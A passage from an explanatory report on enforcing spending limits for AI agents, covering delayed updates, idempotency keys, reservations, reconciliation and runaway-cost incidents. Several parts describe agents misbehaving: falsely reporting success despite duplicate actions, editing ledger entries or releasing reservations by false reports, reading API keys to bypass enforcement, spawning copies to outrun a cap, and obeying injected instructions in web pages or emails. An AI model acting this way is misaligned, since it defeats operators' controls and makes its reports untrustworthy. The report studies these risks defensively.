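Whether the system should take the risk depends on what each mistake costs. Lazouski assigns a gain of 20 to a correct grant and a loss of 100 to a wrong one. A correct refusal gains 10, and a wrong refusal loses 5. If *p* is the chance that the user still qualifies, the system should grant access when

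```
20p − 100(1 − p)  >  −5p + 10(1 − p)
```

which is true when *p* is above about 0.81. The system therefore grants access with two results missing and refuses it with four. If a wrong grant cost 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would rise to about 0.98, and the system would refuse with only two results missing. An agent's permission to delete data therefore calls for fresher values than its permission to read them.

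Finding the probabilities and costs is the hard part. Lazouski suggests estimating the probabilities from past behaviour, but this works poorly for a new user or a newly changed agent.

### How often to check

More frequent checks reduce the risk but take time and money. *Quantitative Evaluation and Reevaluation of Security in Services* (Krautsevich, 2013) compares the risk with the cost of checking in a simulation of a service provider that processes a customer's data. The provider's reputation can be general (the best), normal, suspicious or malicious, and the customer ends the session when a check finds it malicious. Each unit of time brings a gain of 3 while the reputation is acceptable and a loss of 5 while it isn't. Each check costs 2.

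With a fixed interval, the customer did best by checking after every fourth change in reputation. Shorter intervals required too many checks, and longer ones missed too many violations.

Varying the interval improved the result by about 15 per cent. The best schedule checked a provider's reputation after seven changes if its last known value was general, four if it was normal and one if it was suspicious. In this model, a provider with a general reputation, the best level, needs at least three changes to become malicious, so an earlier check would be wasted. A suspicious provider has a 50 per cent chance of becoming malicious at the next change. Krautsevich, Lazouski and colleagues (2013), in *Integration of Quantitative Methods for Risk Evaluation within Usage Control Policies*, built a risk-based schedule into an authorization system.

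The same approach works for a balance, and there it can give a guarantee. If the recorded balance is $60 and agents spend at most $1 a minute, the money lasts at least 60 minutes from the time of the latest use in the record. With five minutes to record a cost and three to stop the agents, the next check can wait 52 minutes. With $12 left, it can wait only four. (Requests that run on after the stop need their own allowance.)

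Checks at intervals can also miss a violation completely. In another of Lazouski's examples, a user may stay connected only while in location B or C. The user moves to A at time 50 and to C at time 60. A system that checks at times 6 and 60 finds the user in a permitted location both times and never ends the session. If the location service reports each change as it happens, the system ends the session at time 54, because delivering and processing the report takes four units of time.

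A count of open connections can go above its limit and come back down between two checks, so a late check can miss the violation. A monthly spending total doesn't fall during the month unless somebody issues a refund, so even a late check finds the excess.

### Setting the limit lower

Google Cloud advises customers to set a cap slightly below their true limit. The delay bound shows how far below it should be:

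```
cap = B − ρD − n × c_max
```

If the true limit is $500, spending can reach $10 a minute, and updates arrive ten minutes late, the cap should be $400. If ten requests of up to $2 each may still be running at the end, the cap should be $380.

The margin can use up a small budget entirely. With a true limit of $100 and the same rate and delay, the cap would have to be zero, even without an allowance for running requests. The operator can fix this by lowering the maximum rate. A rate limit equivalent to $1 a minute reduces the margin to $10 and allows a cap of $90. With a rate limit, the operator can predict how far spending could overshoot a cap that updates late.

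A fixed margin leaves part of the budget unused when agents spend slowly. An operator can reduce the unused amount by lowering the rate limit before the cap takes effect. In the $500 example, ignoring running requests, the system lowers the maximum rate from $10 to $1 a minute when the recorded total reaches $390. If this change also takes up to ten minutes, actual spending is at most $490 when it takes effect. A cap of $490 is then safe, because the last ten minutes can add only $10. An agent that never spends more than $1 a minute can use at least $490 instead of stopping near $400.

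A margin below the budget fails if agents can spend faster than the operator assumed. Suppose one agent spends at most $1 a minute and the cap takes ten minutes to stop it, so the operator sets the cap at $90 to protect a budget of $100. If the agent starts 49 copies of itself just as spending reaches $90, the 50 agents can spend $500 before the cap stops them, for a total of $590.

If the number of agents doubles every minute, the ten minutes cost even more:

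```
1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = $1,023
```

The operator can't solve this by calculating the margin from recent spending, because those figures are late too. When the copies start, the records still show $1 a minute. The formula therefore has to use a maximum rate that some component enforces, not an average the operator has observed. A gateway can enforce this maximum without waiting for the bill, by counting requests and tokens as they pass through. The limit must cover the whole project, because a limit on each agent would give every copy its own allowance.

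A margin also can't remove all risk from a value that has no maximum rate of change. *TRW* (2026) proves this for a value that moves randomly and continuously in both directions. If a system acts on an observation that is at least *δ* old, the chance that the value has crossed a boundary at distance *d* is at least

```
p = 1 − Φ( d / (σ√δ) )
```

where *σ* measures how strongly the value fluctuates and *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. If the typical movement during the delay, *σ√δ*, is $2, the chance is about 16 per cent at a distance of $2 and about 2 per cent at $4. More frequent observation can't bring it to zero, because every observation takes some time to arrive. The remaining option is to hold the action back when the value is too close to the boundary. Spending under an enforced rate limit is easier to control, because it can't move further than *ρD* during the delay.

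### When late credits block permitted use

Late updates can also make a system refuse people who are entitled to access (Krautsevich, Lazouski and colleagues, 2013, *Cost-Effective Enforcement of Access and Usage Control Policies Under Uncertainties*). With a balance, this happens when the system has not yet counted money that has come in.

Because Google's estimates leave out discounts and credits, a customer with a 20 per cent discount and a $1,000 cap loses access when the actual cost is only about $800. The customer can correct for a steady discount by setting the cap at $1,250, but a one-off credit is harder to allow for. After somebody lifts the cap, the service can take up to an hour to return to normal.

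Customers who prepay for the Gemini API can face both errors. Google may cut off use late, letting the balance go negative, and then deduct the shortfall from the next purchase. Once the balance reaches zero, every project on the billing account loses access until Google confirms a new payment. Most card payments clear immediately, but a bank transfer can take several days.

Customers can avoid the gap by adding money before the balance runs out. According to the delay formula, they should pay while the balance still covers the highest rate of spending multiplied by the time a payment takes. If agents spend up to $50 a day and a transfer takes three days, the customer should send the money while at least $150 is left. Google can also charge a card automatically when the balance falls below a chosen amount. These automatic charges need a monthly limit, because otherwise a runaway agent could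 keep spending each new payment.

Refunds to a purchasing agent cause a similar delay. If an agent with a $100 limit buys a $60 part and returns it because it doesn't fit, its balance stays at $40 until the refund arrives, so the ledger blocks a $50 replacement. This is inconvenient but safe, since the seller might reject the return. The operator could raise the limit to $160 to allow the replacement now, but has to lower it again when the refund arrives. Otherwise the agent gets the same $60 from both the higher limit and the refund, and can spend $160 in total.

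## What goes wrong when an update is lost, repeated or wrong?

A late update eventually corrects the balance, but if the ledger misses an update, applies it twice or applies the wrong amount, the error stays until somebody finds it. Many of these errors start with a crash during an update or a reply that doesn't arrive.

### A crash between the purchase and the debit

Suppose an agent with a $100 budget orders a $30 part from an online shop. The enforcement point has to send the order and debit the ledger, and it may crash between the two steps.

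| Sequence | State after the crash | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Send the order, then debit | The shop has charged $30, and the balance is still $100 | The agent can spend $130 |
| Debit, then send the order | The balance is $70, and the shop has received nothing | The agent loses $30 of its budget |

As with the one-time certificates described earlier, a system that must keep to its limit should debit the budget before it sends an order, because a crash between the two steps can then only waste part of the budget. The debit also leaves a record to investigate. If the system sends the order first and crashes before the debit, the ledger has no record of the order, so nobody knows that a debit is missing.

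A single transaction covering both the debit and the charge would remove both errors, but the shop records its charge outside the operator's database, so undoing the debit there wouldn't undo the charge. To take part in the transaction, the shop would have to keep the order provisional until the ledger confirmed the debit, and ordinary shops don't offer this.

Without the shop's cooperation, the software can't tell whether the crash came just before or just after the order was sent, because the ledger shows the same $30 debit either way. If it sends the order after restarting, the agent may get two parts, but if it doesn't, the agent may get none.

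### When the reply doesn't arrive

A lost reply creates the same doubt even if nothing crashes. When a request times out, the service may never have received it, may have carried it out, or may still be working on it. A simple retry is correct only if the service never received the request.

Checking the shop's list of orders before retrying helps if the first order has already gone through. It can't rule out an order that is still on its way, as Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves for services that can't recognise repeats:

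1. Suppose the first order never reached the shop. The software can complete the purchase only by ordering again, and it does so within some time *T*.
2. Now suppose the first order is only delayed, and won't appear in the list until after *T*. Up to that point, the software sees exactly what it saw in the first case, so it orders again.
3. The delayed order then arrives, and the agent has bought two parts.

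The software can avoid this if it knows the longest possible delay and waits that long before checking. If it doesn't know the longest delay, it can't rule this out, however many times it checks.

Li also measured how often agents cause such duplicates. The agents worked with simulated services for billing, email and similar tasks, under instructions to perform every action exactly once. These are the results for six of the stronger models:

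| Fault | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service carried out the request, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| The request was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The models usually checked before retrying, which works when a reply is lost but not when a request is delayed. When the network delivered a request twice, they saw only a normal confirmation, so they had no reason to check. Across all the models, the agent reported completing the task in 90 per cent of the runs with duplicates. An operator who relies on agents' reports would miss most of these errors.

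Other software can retry requests and create duplicates that the agent never sees. When Li added a layer that repeated failed requests up to three times, as many client libraries do, the share of runs that performed every action exactly once fell from 72 to 50 per cent.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a unique label that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiver can recognise a repeat. (An operation is "idempotent" if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once.) The sender creates one key for each intended purchase and reuses it for every attempt at that purchase.

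In the next table, the agent orders the $30 part and the shop's reply gets lost. In the last column, both the ledger and the shop check for keys.

| Event | Without a key | With key K1 |
|---|---|---|
| The enforcement point debits $30 and sends the order | Balance $70 | Balance $70 |
| The shop charges $30, but its reply gets lost | $30 charged | $30 charged |
| After a timeout, the agent orders again | The ledger debits another $30, leaving $40 | The ledger finds K1 and leaves the balance at $70 |
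| The second order reaches the shop | The shop charges another $30 | The shop finds K1 and repeats its first reply |
| Result | Two parts for $60 | One part for $30 |

The shop and the ledger both need to check for repeated requests. If only the shop checks, the agent pays $30 but the ledger shows $60, which wastes $30 of the agent's budget. If only the ledger checks, the agent pays $60 but the ledger shows $30, so the ledger doesn't show the overspending.

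Keys also make it safe to retry an order after a crash. The enforcement point saves the key with the debit before it sends the order. After a restart, it can send the order again with the same key, and the shop will carry it out once whether or not the first attempt arrived. If the software kept the key only in memory, the crash would erase it, and the retry would carry a new key that the shop doesn't recognise.

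According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the payment company stores its first reply for each key and returns it for every repeat, even if that reply was a server error. It rejects a repeated key if the details of the request have changed, so an agent can't use the key from a $30 purchase to make a $300 one. Jena and Dalal (2025) proposed similar rules as a web standard in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft that expired in April 2026. Under their rules, a server that receives a repeat while still processing the first request reports a conflict instead of starting again.

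Services keep keys only for a limited time. Stripe may delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, after which a request with that key counts as new. Chargebee, a billing service, recognises repeats for only 30 minutes. An agent that pauses overnight and then retries with the correct key could buy the part twice from a service with Chargebee's rule. Once the time limit has passed, the software should check whether the first purchase went through before retrying.

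Under the rule in *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a retry is justified if it carries the original key and the service still recognises that key, or if there is proof that the first attempt ended without any effect and can't have one later. An empty search result isn't such proof.

In Li's experiments, letting every non-repeatable action accept a key reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 28 to 4 per cent. None of the 432 retries that reused a delayed request's original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to it.

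Models can also pick the wrong key. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the correct key and asked what to do after a timeout, it reused the key in all 40 trials. When the prompt also contained an invalid key labelled as a "candidate recovery key", it used the correct one in only 10 of 40 trials and retried with the invalid one in 11. Two other GPT-5.6 models made no such mistakes. Having the enforcement point create and attach the keys is still safer, because the result then doesn't depend on the model.

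*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) takes this approach. Its software computes each key from the agent, the action's type and details, and a time period. This works as long as the software saves the key. If it has to recompute the key after a new period has begun, the retry gets a different key. If the agent intends two identical purchases within one period, both get the same key and the shop ignores the second. Saving a random key with each intended purchase avoids both errors.

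### How *Agent libOS* handles unknown outcomes

Many services don't accept keys, so a budget system also needs a rule for actions whose outcome stays unknown. *Agent libOS*, the design for agent software mentioned earlier, handles each outside action in four steps:

1. In one local transaction, it confirms that the agent may act, reserves the most that the action can use, and records what it is about to do.
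2. It checks the permissions again and sends the request.
3. It records whether the action succeeded, failed or has an unknown outcome.
4. It settles the reservation.

Suppose an agent has 100,000 tokens left and the system reserves 25,000 for a model call:

| Outcome | What happens to the reservation | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| The call certainly never started | The system returns all of it | 100,000 |
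| The call used 8,000 tokens | The system charges 8,000 and returns the rest | 92,000 |
| Unknown, with no usage figure | The system charges all 25,000 | 75,000 |

This is stricter than the telephone standard described earlier, which returns the reserved units when it detects a failure. In *Agent libOS*, a timeout or a crashed program never counts as evidence that nothing happened. The drawback is that four unknown outcomes in a row would use up the agent's 100,000 tokens, even if none of the calls had reached the provider.

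If the system crashes before step 4, the reservation stays open. If the developer has installed a way to check what happened, the software looks for evidence after a restart, such as a receipt from the provider. Otherwise the outcome stays unknown, and the software doesn't send the request again. A person may then have to decide what to do.

The evaluation tested this recovery with crashes at six points in the process. After each crash, the restarted system sent no action to the provider a second time. In another test, the system found and resolved 1,000 unfinished actions among 100,000 records. The tests did not measure how much the extra records slow down normal work. They also did not cover dollar limits, because the budget counts tokens, calls and other units instead of money. Tests with a real model used only one model configuration, and business services such as email and customer records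 were local stand-ins.

### Reservations that nobody closes

If a program crashes and never restarts, its reservation holds money out of the balance indefinitely. Enough such crashes would block all further spending, even if no call had cost anything. Many systems therefore give reservations an expiry time, after which the money returns to the balance.

If a reservation expires while its action is still running, agents can overspend their budget. Suppose agents with a $10 budget have spent $6, and one of them reserves the other $4 for a research job. The reservation expires after ten minutes, but the job takes 15. At ten minutes the ledger returns the $4 to the budget, and another agent spends it. When the first job finishes and costs $4, total spending is $14.

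What happens next depends on whether the ledger accepts a cost for an expired reservation. It should, even if this takes the total above the limit, because it can then refuse further requests. The overshoot is at most the sum of the expired reservations whose actions are still running:

```
total cost  ≤  B + (expired reservations with running actions)
```

This bound fails if the ledger rejects the late cost because the reservation no longer exists. An agent whose jobs always outlast their reservations could then run any number of them, one after another, without the ledger recording any of their cost.

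A longer expiry makes the mistake rarer but keeps abandoned money out of use for longer. Li simulated requests with delays ranging from 40 seconds to two hours. Half the delayed requests took effect within five minutes, 62 per cent within 15 minutes and 82 per cent within an hour, so a one-hour expiry would return the money too early in the other 18 per cent of cases. Li chose these delays for the experiment, and real services will have different ones.

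The system can safely return the reserved money automatically if the provider guarantees to stop the action before the reservation expires. For other actions, the system should ask the provider for the action's status when the reservation expires. If the provider can't supply it, the system can charge the full reservation and correct the charge when the bill arrives. Signals that the agent's program is still running aren't a reliable way to tell whether the action has stopped, because the program can crash while the provider continues the action.

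### When the recorded amount is wrong

An update can also arrive on time, exactly once, and still contain the wrong number.

**Missing usage reports.** When a model's answer arrives piece by piece, the provider may report the token count only at the end. Khan points out that this report may never come if the client cancels the answer. Suppose an agent sends Claude Opus 5.5 a prompt of 100,000 tokens and cancels after 3,000 tokens of output. At the normal prices given earlier, this request costs 46 cents. Software that treats a missing report as zero usage returns the whole reservation and records no charge.

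This error has occurred in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to model providers and tracks their cost. Version 1.84.10 contained three fixes for interrupted answers. They recover missing output tokens and costs for Anthropic's models, and record partial spending when an answer breaks off. A missing report should count as an unknown cost, which means keeping the reservation until a better figure is available.

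The ledger records too little spending if the operator's price list is outdated after a price increase. If a provider raises its price from $4 to $5 per million tokens and the operator doesn't update the list, the ledger records $100 for every $125 the provider bills. A reservation doesn't prevent this, because the system calculates it from the same list. The error grows with every call, whereas a single lost update causes an error of fixed size.

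**Charges in the wrong place.** Many systems label each request with the customer or project that should pay for it. FutureSearch based its billing on LiteLLM's labels. It upgraded LiteLLM without noticing that the labels' behaviour had changed, and its billing failed. FutureSearch says LiteLLM's developers had published a fix on 12 May 2026, three weeks before it installed a version without the fix. Requests that lose their label don't count towards a limit tied to that label, even if the company's total is correct.

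**Repeated refunds.** If an agent returns a $60 part and the refund message arrives twice, a ledger that credits every message adds $120 to the balance. The agent can then spend $60 more than its limit. To prevent this, the ledger should store an identifier for each refund and apply it only once. It should also reject any refund that would bring the total refunded above the original charge, which catches a repeat that arrives under a new identifier.

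**Faulty resets.** A restart can erase a counter held in memory, as with the Docker budgets described earlier. Scheduled resets can also fail. In some versions of LiteLLM, the program that starts a new budget period set the spending counter to zero too early, then failed without reporting an error for every key created through the user interface. The recorded spending for those keys kept its value from the end of the old period, and each time the program ran, users could briefly exceed their budgets. Version 1.84.4 fixed this. A ledger can avoid resets by storing the period with each charge and adding up only the current period's charges. The total for December starts at zero because there are no December charges yet.

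### Who may write to the ledger

All these safeguards fail if the agent can edit the numbers. An agent with write access could lower its recorded spending because it wants to finish a task, or because a web page it reads contains instructions to do so. Each kind of change should therefore belong to a component or person that doesn't benefit from a false entry:

| Change | Who makes it |
|---|---|
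| Reservation | The enforcement point |
| Actual cost or refund | Software that receives the provider's reports directly |
| New limit | The operator |
| Correction of an old entry | A person or program that compares the ledger with the bill |

An agent shouldn't have indirect write access to the ledger either. If it can release a reservation by reporting that a call failed, it can run the call, keep the result and get the reserved amount back. Even an honest agent may be wrong about what happened, as the false reports of success in Li's experiments show. The agent can ask for an investigation, but the ledger should change only on evidence from the provider.

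The agent must also be unable to bypass the enforcement point. If it can read the provider's API key from a configuration file, it can call the provider directly, and the ledger will never record the cost. Khan similarly notes that when budget software runs alongside the agent, code outside the software's control can always bypass it. The operator should store the key with the enforcement point and give the agent no credential for that provider.

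*Agent libOS* treats the model's output, the files it reads and the replies of outside services as potentially hostile, but it can't stop an administrator with direct access to the database from altering records, so the administrator still has to be trusted. An operator can make such changes easier to detect by adding corrections as new entries instead of overwriting old ones, and by keeping a copy that the administrator can't change.

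### Comparing the ledger with the bill

Reconciliation means comparing the ledger with the provider's bill, ideally one entry at a time. A charge that appears only on the bill suggests a lost debit or a call that bypassed the enforcement point. An entry that appears only in the ledger may be a debit for an action that never happened, or a duplicate debit for one that did. If an entry appears in both but the amounts differ, the price or the usage report is probably wrong.

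Comparing totals alone can miss errors that cancel out. If the ledger has lost one $5 charge and recorded another twice, its total matches the bill. But if the two charges belong to different agents, one agent has $5 too much to spend and the other $5 too little.

*FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) simulates a merchant whose payment processor, ledger, order system and bank receive separate messages about each payment. A repeated message doesn't affect the processor's record, because the processor keeps one status per payment, but the ledger records the payment twice. The ledger's entries don't show that they describe the same payment, so the merchant can find the error only by comparing them with the processor's record.

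A mismatch may also be temporary. In one of Sharma's cases, a payment goes through 300 seconds after the start, but the message that should update the processor's status page gets lost. The page correctly shows the payment as pending at 120 seconds, but still shows it as pending after it has gone through. The bank's record doesn't show the money until 360 seconds. An agent that concludes the payment has failed and resubmits it under a new key charges the customer twice. Correcting a ledger too early can cause a similar error, because the missing update may still arrive and apply the same change again. Corrections should therefore carry the original transaction's identifier, so that the ledger can recognise a late duplicate.

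The main weakness of reconciliation for a spending limit is that it finds errors only after the money has been spent. Suppose agents have a limit of $200 a day, but the outdated price list from the earlier example lets them spend $250 a day. If the operator compares the records once a month, the overspending reaches $1,500 in 30 days. If the operator compares them daily and the bill arrives one day late, the overspending is about $100 by the time the operator notices.

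Better cost figures would shorten this delay, but they are often missing. Khan collected 110 reports and feature requests about agent budgets from public bug trackers, and 22 concerned costs that users couldn't see properly. The only larger category was agents stuck in retry loops, with 27.

An operator can limit the damage in the meantime by setting a second cap with the provider, slightly above its own limit. The provider calculates spending from its own prices and usage records, so this cap also covers calls missing from the operator's ledger. With a provider cap of $6,300 a month, the agents in the example could exceed their intended $6,000 by about $300, plus whatever they spent during the provider's own delay, even if nobody compared the records until the end of the month.

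## Which limits have held in tests and in use?

Developers often learn that a spending limit is missing or broken when a user reports an unexpected bill. The 110 reports that Khan collected come from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code and discuss known problems. They cover 21 projects and date from 2023 to April 2026. Khan counts 63 as confirmed overruns. In another 28, a project's maintainer acknowledged that a budget function was missing or faulty. Fourteen are requests for such a function, and five are borderline.

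### How far the catalog can be trusted

Khan considered projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity, that either offered a budget setting or already had a complaint about runaway costs. Khan searched for terms such as "infinite loop", "token limit" and "runaway". The catalog includes only reports with a stated loss, a description of the fault or an acknowledgement from a maintainer. Because this method selects for failure, the catalog can show that the same faults recur in separately developed software, but not what share of agents overspend.

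As a partial check, Khan chose 20 popular projects without first searching for cost problems and found possible cases in 12. Only one person classified these cases, mostly from a title and a first comment.

Two people independently gave each entry in the main catalog one of four labels: fixed bug, unfixed bug, statement by a maintainer or feature request. They agreed on 101 of 113 ratings (there were more ratings than entries because a few entries changed during the work). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when raters always agree, was 0.84. The figure of 63 confirmed overruns comes from a separate grouping that the raters did not score, in which Khan left out 19 of the 82 entries labeled as bugs.

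Khan also assigned each of the 110 entries a main cause:

| Main cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Poor cost visibility | 22 |
| Growing amounts of text in each model call | 13 |
| Costs multiplied by storage | 13 |
| No working budget function | 12 |
| Delegation to sub-agents | 11 |
| Provider settings that the software silently dropped | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

These counts are rough. When a second rater assigned the causes, agreement with the first was only moderate (kappa 0.44). They agreed most on poor cost visibility (0.78) and on images and other media (0.65). The other categories overlap more, partly because one incident can have several causes. For example, an agent stuck in a retry loop may also resend a longer conversation at each attempt.

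The largest loss in the catalog was about $2,150, reported by a single user. A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days because of a loop in the function that shortens long conversations. In Mastra, a framework for building agents, a component that observes the agent's work sent up to 2 million tokens in a single model call. At $4 per million tokens, a call of that size would cost $8 but count as only one call toward a limit on calls.

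Developers fixed several of these faults within two days of a report. Khan found no fault that developers fixed before it affected a user, but a catalog of reported overruns would be unlikely to include one.

### An agent that spent $50,000 in an hour

Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, reports a much larger loss in *AI risk and resilience* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) covered the report for the trade press in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) summarises the case in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

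A global financial-services company used an agent to resolve anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, and in under an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 calls and ran up about $50,000 in charges.

Each call cost about $3.30 on average, and the agent spent more than $800 a minute. At that rate, a cap that takes effect ten minutes late would allow over $8,000 in overspending. If a ledger had reserved $4 before each call, a $1,000 limit would have stopped the agent after about 300 calls, or a little over a minute.

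An alarm based on billed costs could have come too late to help. On AWS, logs record a model call within minutes, but its cost appears in the billing data a day later, according to InfoQ (2026). An alarm based on the number of calls can therefore go off much sooner. If an agent normally makes 100 calls an hour, an alarm set at 1,000 calls would have gone off after about four minutes in this case, plus the delay in the logs.

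The agent cost the company money and also disrupted live transactions. It could write directly to the company's billing databases, and a spending limit doesn't control what a call does to a database. Churchill recommends a hard limit checked before each paid action. Churchill also recommends that such an agent only propose corrections, which a person or a second check then applies. This second measure would have protected the databases even while the agent was within its budget.

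An operator can also lose money despite having a limit. Morales reports in Tom's Hardware that a Google Cloud customer with a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap was billed $18,000 after an attacker used an exposed API key to send 60,000 requests. If those requests made up the whole bill, they cost 30 cents each on average, and the cap should have stopped them after about 4,700. A provider's cap has to stop an attacker the same way it stops a faulty agent, by refusing requests.

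### Six tools on one retry loop

To compare limits under the same conditions, Khan took a retry loop from the catalog and ran it on Claude Sonnet 4 with a limit of $0.02. Khan tested six tools, with 30 runs of each. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are frameworks for building agents:

| Tool | What it limits | Runs over $0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 20 steps | 30 of 30 |
| CrewAI | 5 iterations | 30 of 30 |
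| AutoGen | 4 turns | 30 of 30 |
| LangGraph with a cost monitor | Dollars, checked after each call | 30 of 30 |
| LiteLLM gateway | Dollars, checked after each call | 30 of 30 |
| Khan's library | Dollars, reserved before each call | 0 of 30 |

The first three tools overshot because they count steps instead of money. In a related test with a spending limit of $0.0054, spending on an Anthropic model under step limits reached as much as about $0.075, or 1,395 per cent of the spending limit. Khan included these tools because the catalog shows developers using step limits as if they were spending limits.

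The cost monitor and the gateway do count money, but they add a call's cost only after the call returns. Suppose the limit is 2 cents, an agent has spent 1.6 cents, and its next call will cost 0.7 cents. The tool allows the call because 1.6 is below the limit, and the total rises to 2.3 cents. For an agent that makes one call at a time, the excess is always less than the cost of one call. In the table, any overshoot counts as a failure, however small. One extra call matters much less with a limit of $1,000 than with a limit of 2 cents, so adding costs after each call can be good enough for a large budget.

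The result for Khan's library may overstate how well it works, because the library can also stay within a limit by blocking every call. It did so in another run of the same task, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it estimated that one call would cost 3.3 cents, about six times the limit of 0.54 cents. If its estimate was similar in the six-tool comparison, even the first call would have exceeded the 2-cent limit.

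A test on the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 is more informative. With the same 2-cent limit, a Python counter, Khan's library and Ye and Tan's Agent Contracts software each allowed one call, refused the second and stayed within the limit. All three checked the estimated cost before each call.

The six-tool comparison ran each tool 30 times at a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, so each tool's 30 runs were nearly identical, like the trials of the three-agent race. Khan therefore ran the library another 160 times on two models, at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. No run went over the limit, and the library did not wrongly refuse any calls. If all 160 runs were independent, we could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of overshoot in these conditions is below about 2 per cent. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because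 the runs at temperature 0 were again nearly identical.

The library itself was not necessary for this result. With a single agent and the same cost estimate, a four-line counter in Python also stayed within the limit in all 30 runs. Such a counter can be as simple as this:

```
if spent + estimate(request) > limit:
    refuse
reply = call_model(request)
spent = spent + cost(reply)
```

Without the estimate in the first line, the counter would work like the after-call checks.

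This counter is safe only when calls run one at a time. Sub-agents that share it also need the lock and reservation described earlier, which a programmer has to remember to add.

### What affine types can prevent

Khan's library uses the programming language Rust to catch some of these mistakes before the program runs. A type specifies what a program may do with a value, and the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, checks that the code complies. A program can copy ordinary numbers freely, but a Rust programmer can also define types whose values the program cannot copy and can no longer use in their old place after passing them on. Such a type is affine, meaning that the program may use each value at most once, as in the affine logic described earlier.

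A budget in the library is a value of this kind. In simplified form:

```
(rest, receipt1) = budget.spend(200)
(more, receipt2) = budget.spend(200)     // compile error
```

The first line uses up *budget* and returns *rest*, a new budget with 200 fewer units. The second line spends from *budget* again, so the compiler rejects the program. The programmer has to spend from *rest* instead. Splitting a budget also uses up the original and returns two smaller budgets that add up to it.

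Khan translated the race into three Rust programs. One gave the same budget to two sub-agents, another copied the budget, and the third kept using the original budget after splitting it. The compiler rejected all three, as well as every program in a separate set of nine tests for similar errors.

Khan chose the affine rule over the linear one because discarding a budget can only reduce spending, so it can't cause the limit to be exceeded.

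The type ensures that the program subtracts from each budget correctly, but the amount it subtracts is an estimate and doesn't limit what the provider charges. If the program reserves 200 units for a call and the provider bills 400, the program still compiles and the agent overspends.

The protection also applies only within one running copy of the program. If an operator runs the program on two servers and each copy creates a $10 budget, the agents can spend $20, even though both copies compile without errors. A limit across servers still needs a shared ledger. Within one copy, any code that can create a new budget can get around the old one, so the library allows only code on an operator-controlled list to create budgets.

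Khan also tested the library with four sub-agents that ran at the same time in Rig, the Rust framework, and shared a limit of 5 cents. Together they made 23 calls for 4 cents, so the total limit held. But the library served the sub-agents in order of arrival, so it didn't divide the money fairly. One sub-agent made 11 calls and another made only two.

Khan estimates that a special type could have removed the cause of at most about 12 of the 110 cases in the catalog, those in which a framework had no working budget function. In the other 98, a limit that the program checks as it runs would have capped the loss without fixing the underlying fault. None of the 21 projects is written in Rust, and most of the incidents come from Python software. For those projects, a counter with a lock, or a database that checks and subtracts in one step, is more practical than a special type.

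### A proof before each call

A compiler checks a program before it runs, but an agent decides many of its actions while it runs. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) therefore requires the agent to submit, with every tool call, a mathematical proof that the call respects an agreed contract.

In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract limits total commitments to 2,000 euros, including fees, and requires every hotel to have a rating of at least 7 out of 10. A program called the Airlock stands between the agent and its tools, and handles each call in four steps:

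1. The agent proposes a call and supplies a proof.
2. The Airlock works out the statement that the proof has to establish, using the contract, a description of the tool and the information the agent can see.
3. A small proof checker tests the proof.
4. If the proof is correct, the Airlock makes the call and returns the result. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent receives an error message and can try again.

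For a booking at hotel *h* that can cost up to *a* euros, the budget and rating rules come down to:

```
spent + a ≤ 2000   and   rating(h) ≥ 7
```

If the agent has already booked one night for 900 euros, it can prove the budget part for a second booking of up to 1,100 euros. A booking of 1,200 euros would exceed the budget, so no valid proof exists for it. The proof has to cover every outcome that the tool's description allows. If a hotel may add a fee of 50 euros, the price plus the fee must fit within the remaining 1,100 euros, just as funds reserved in advance must cover the highest possible cost.

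The contract lets the agent decide how to divide the money between the three nights, and it works without any judgement of the agent's motives. In the example, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no recorded rating, and when the agent requests one, it comes back as 5, below the contract's minimum. When a hostile email tells the agent to send the family's passport to an unknown address, the Airlock doesn't have to detect the attack, because it rejects any address that isn't on the approved list.

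Ciliberto and colleagues prove two guarantees and have written the proofs in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check them. The first is that the contract's constraints hold at every moment, whatever the agent tries. The second covers how the contract ends. The Airlock releases the payment it has been holding if the agent proves that it has reached the goal, and refunds the payment if the deadline passes first.

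Both guarantees apply even to a malicious agent, but they depend on assumptions about everything around it:

- The proof checker and the Airlock's software work correctly.
- The agent can act on the outside world only through the contract's tools.
- The descriptions of the tools match what the tools actually do.
- The contract expresses what the parties want.

The most likely weak point of a spending limit is the tool descriptions. If a description says a booking never costs more than the stated amount, and the hotel later adds a charge, the agent's proof is valid but the family still pays more than 2,000 euros. A reservation of funds has the same weakness when its estimate is too low.

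With a plain spending limit, the proof amounts to the comparison a ledger would make anyway, so the method adds little. It is more useful when a contract combines a budget with other conditions and its author can't foresee every safe way to meet them. But the agent has to find a proof for each call, which may take a lot of searching even though checking it is easy. Ciliberto and colleagues develop the method for one agent under one contract, so their guarantees don't directly cover several agents that share a balance.

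### Five tests for any limit

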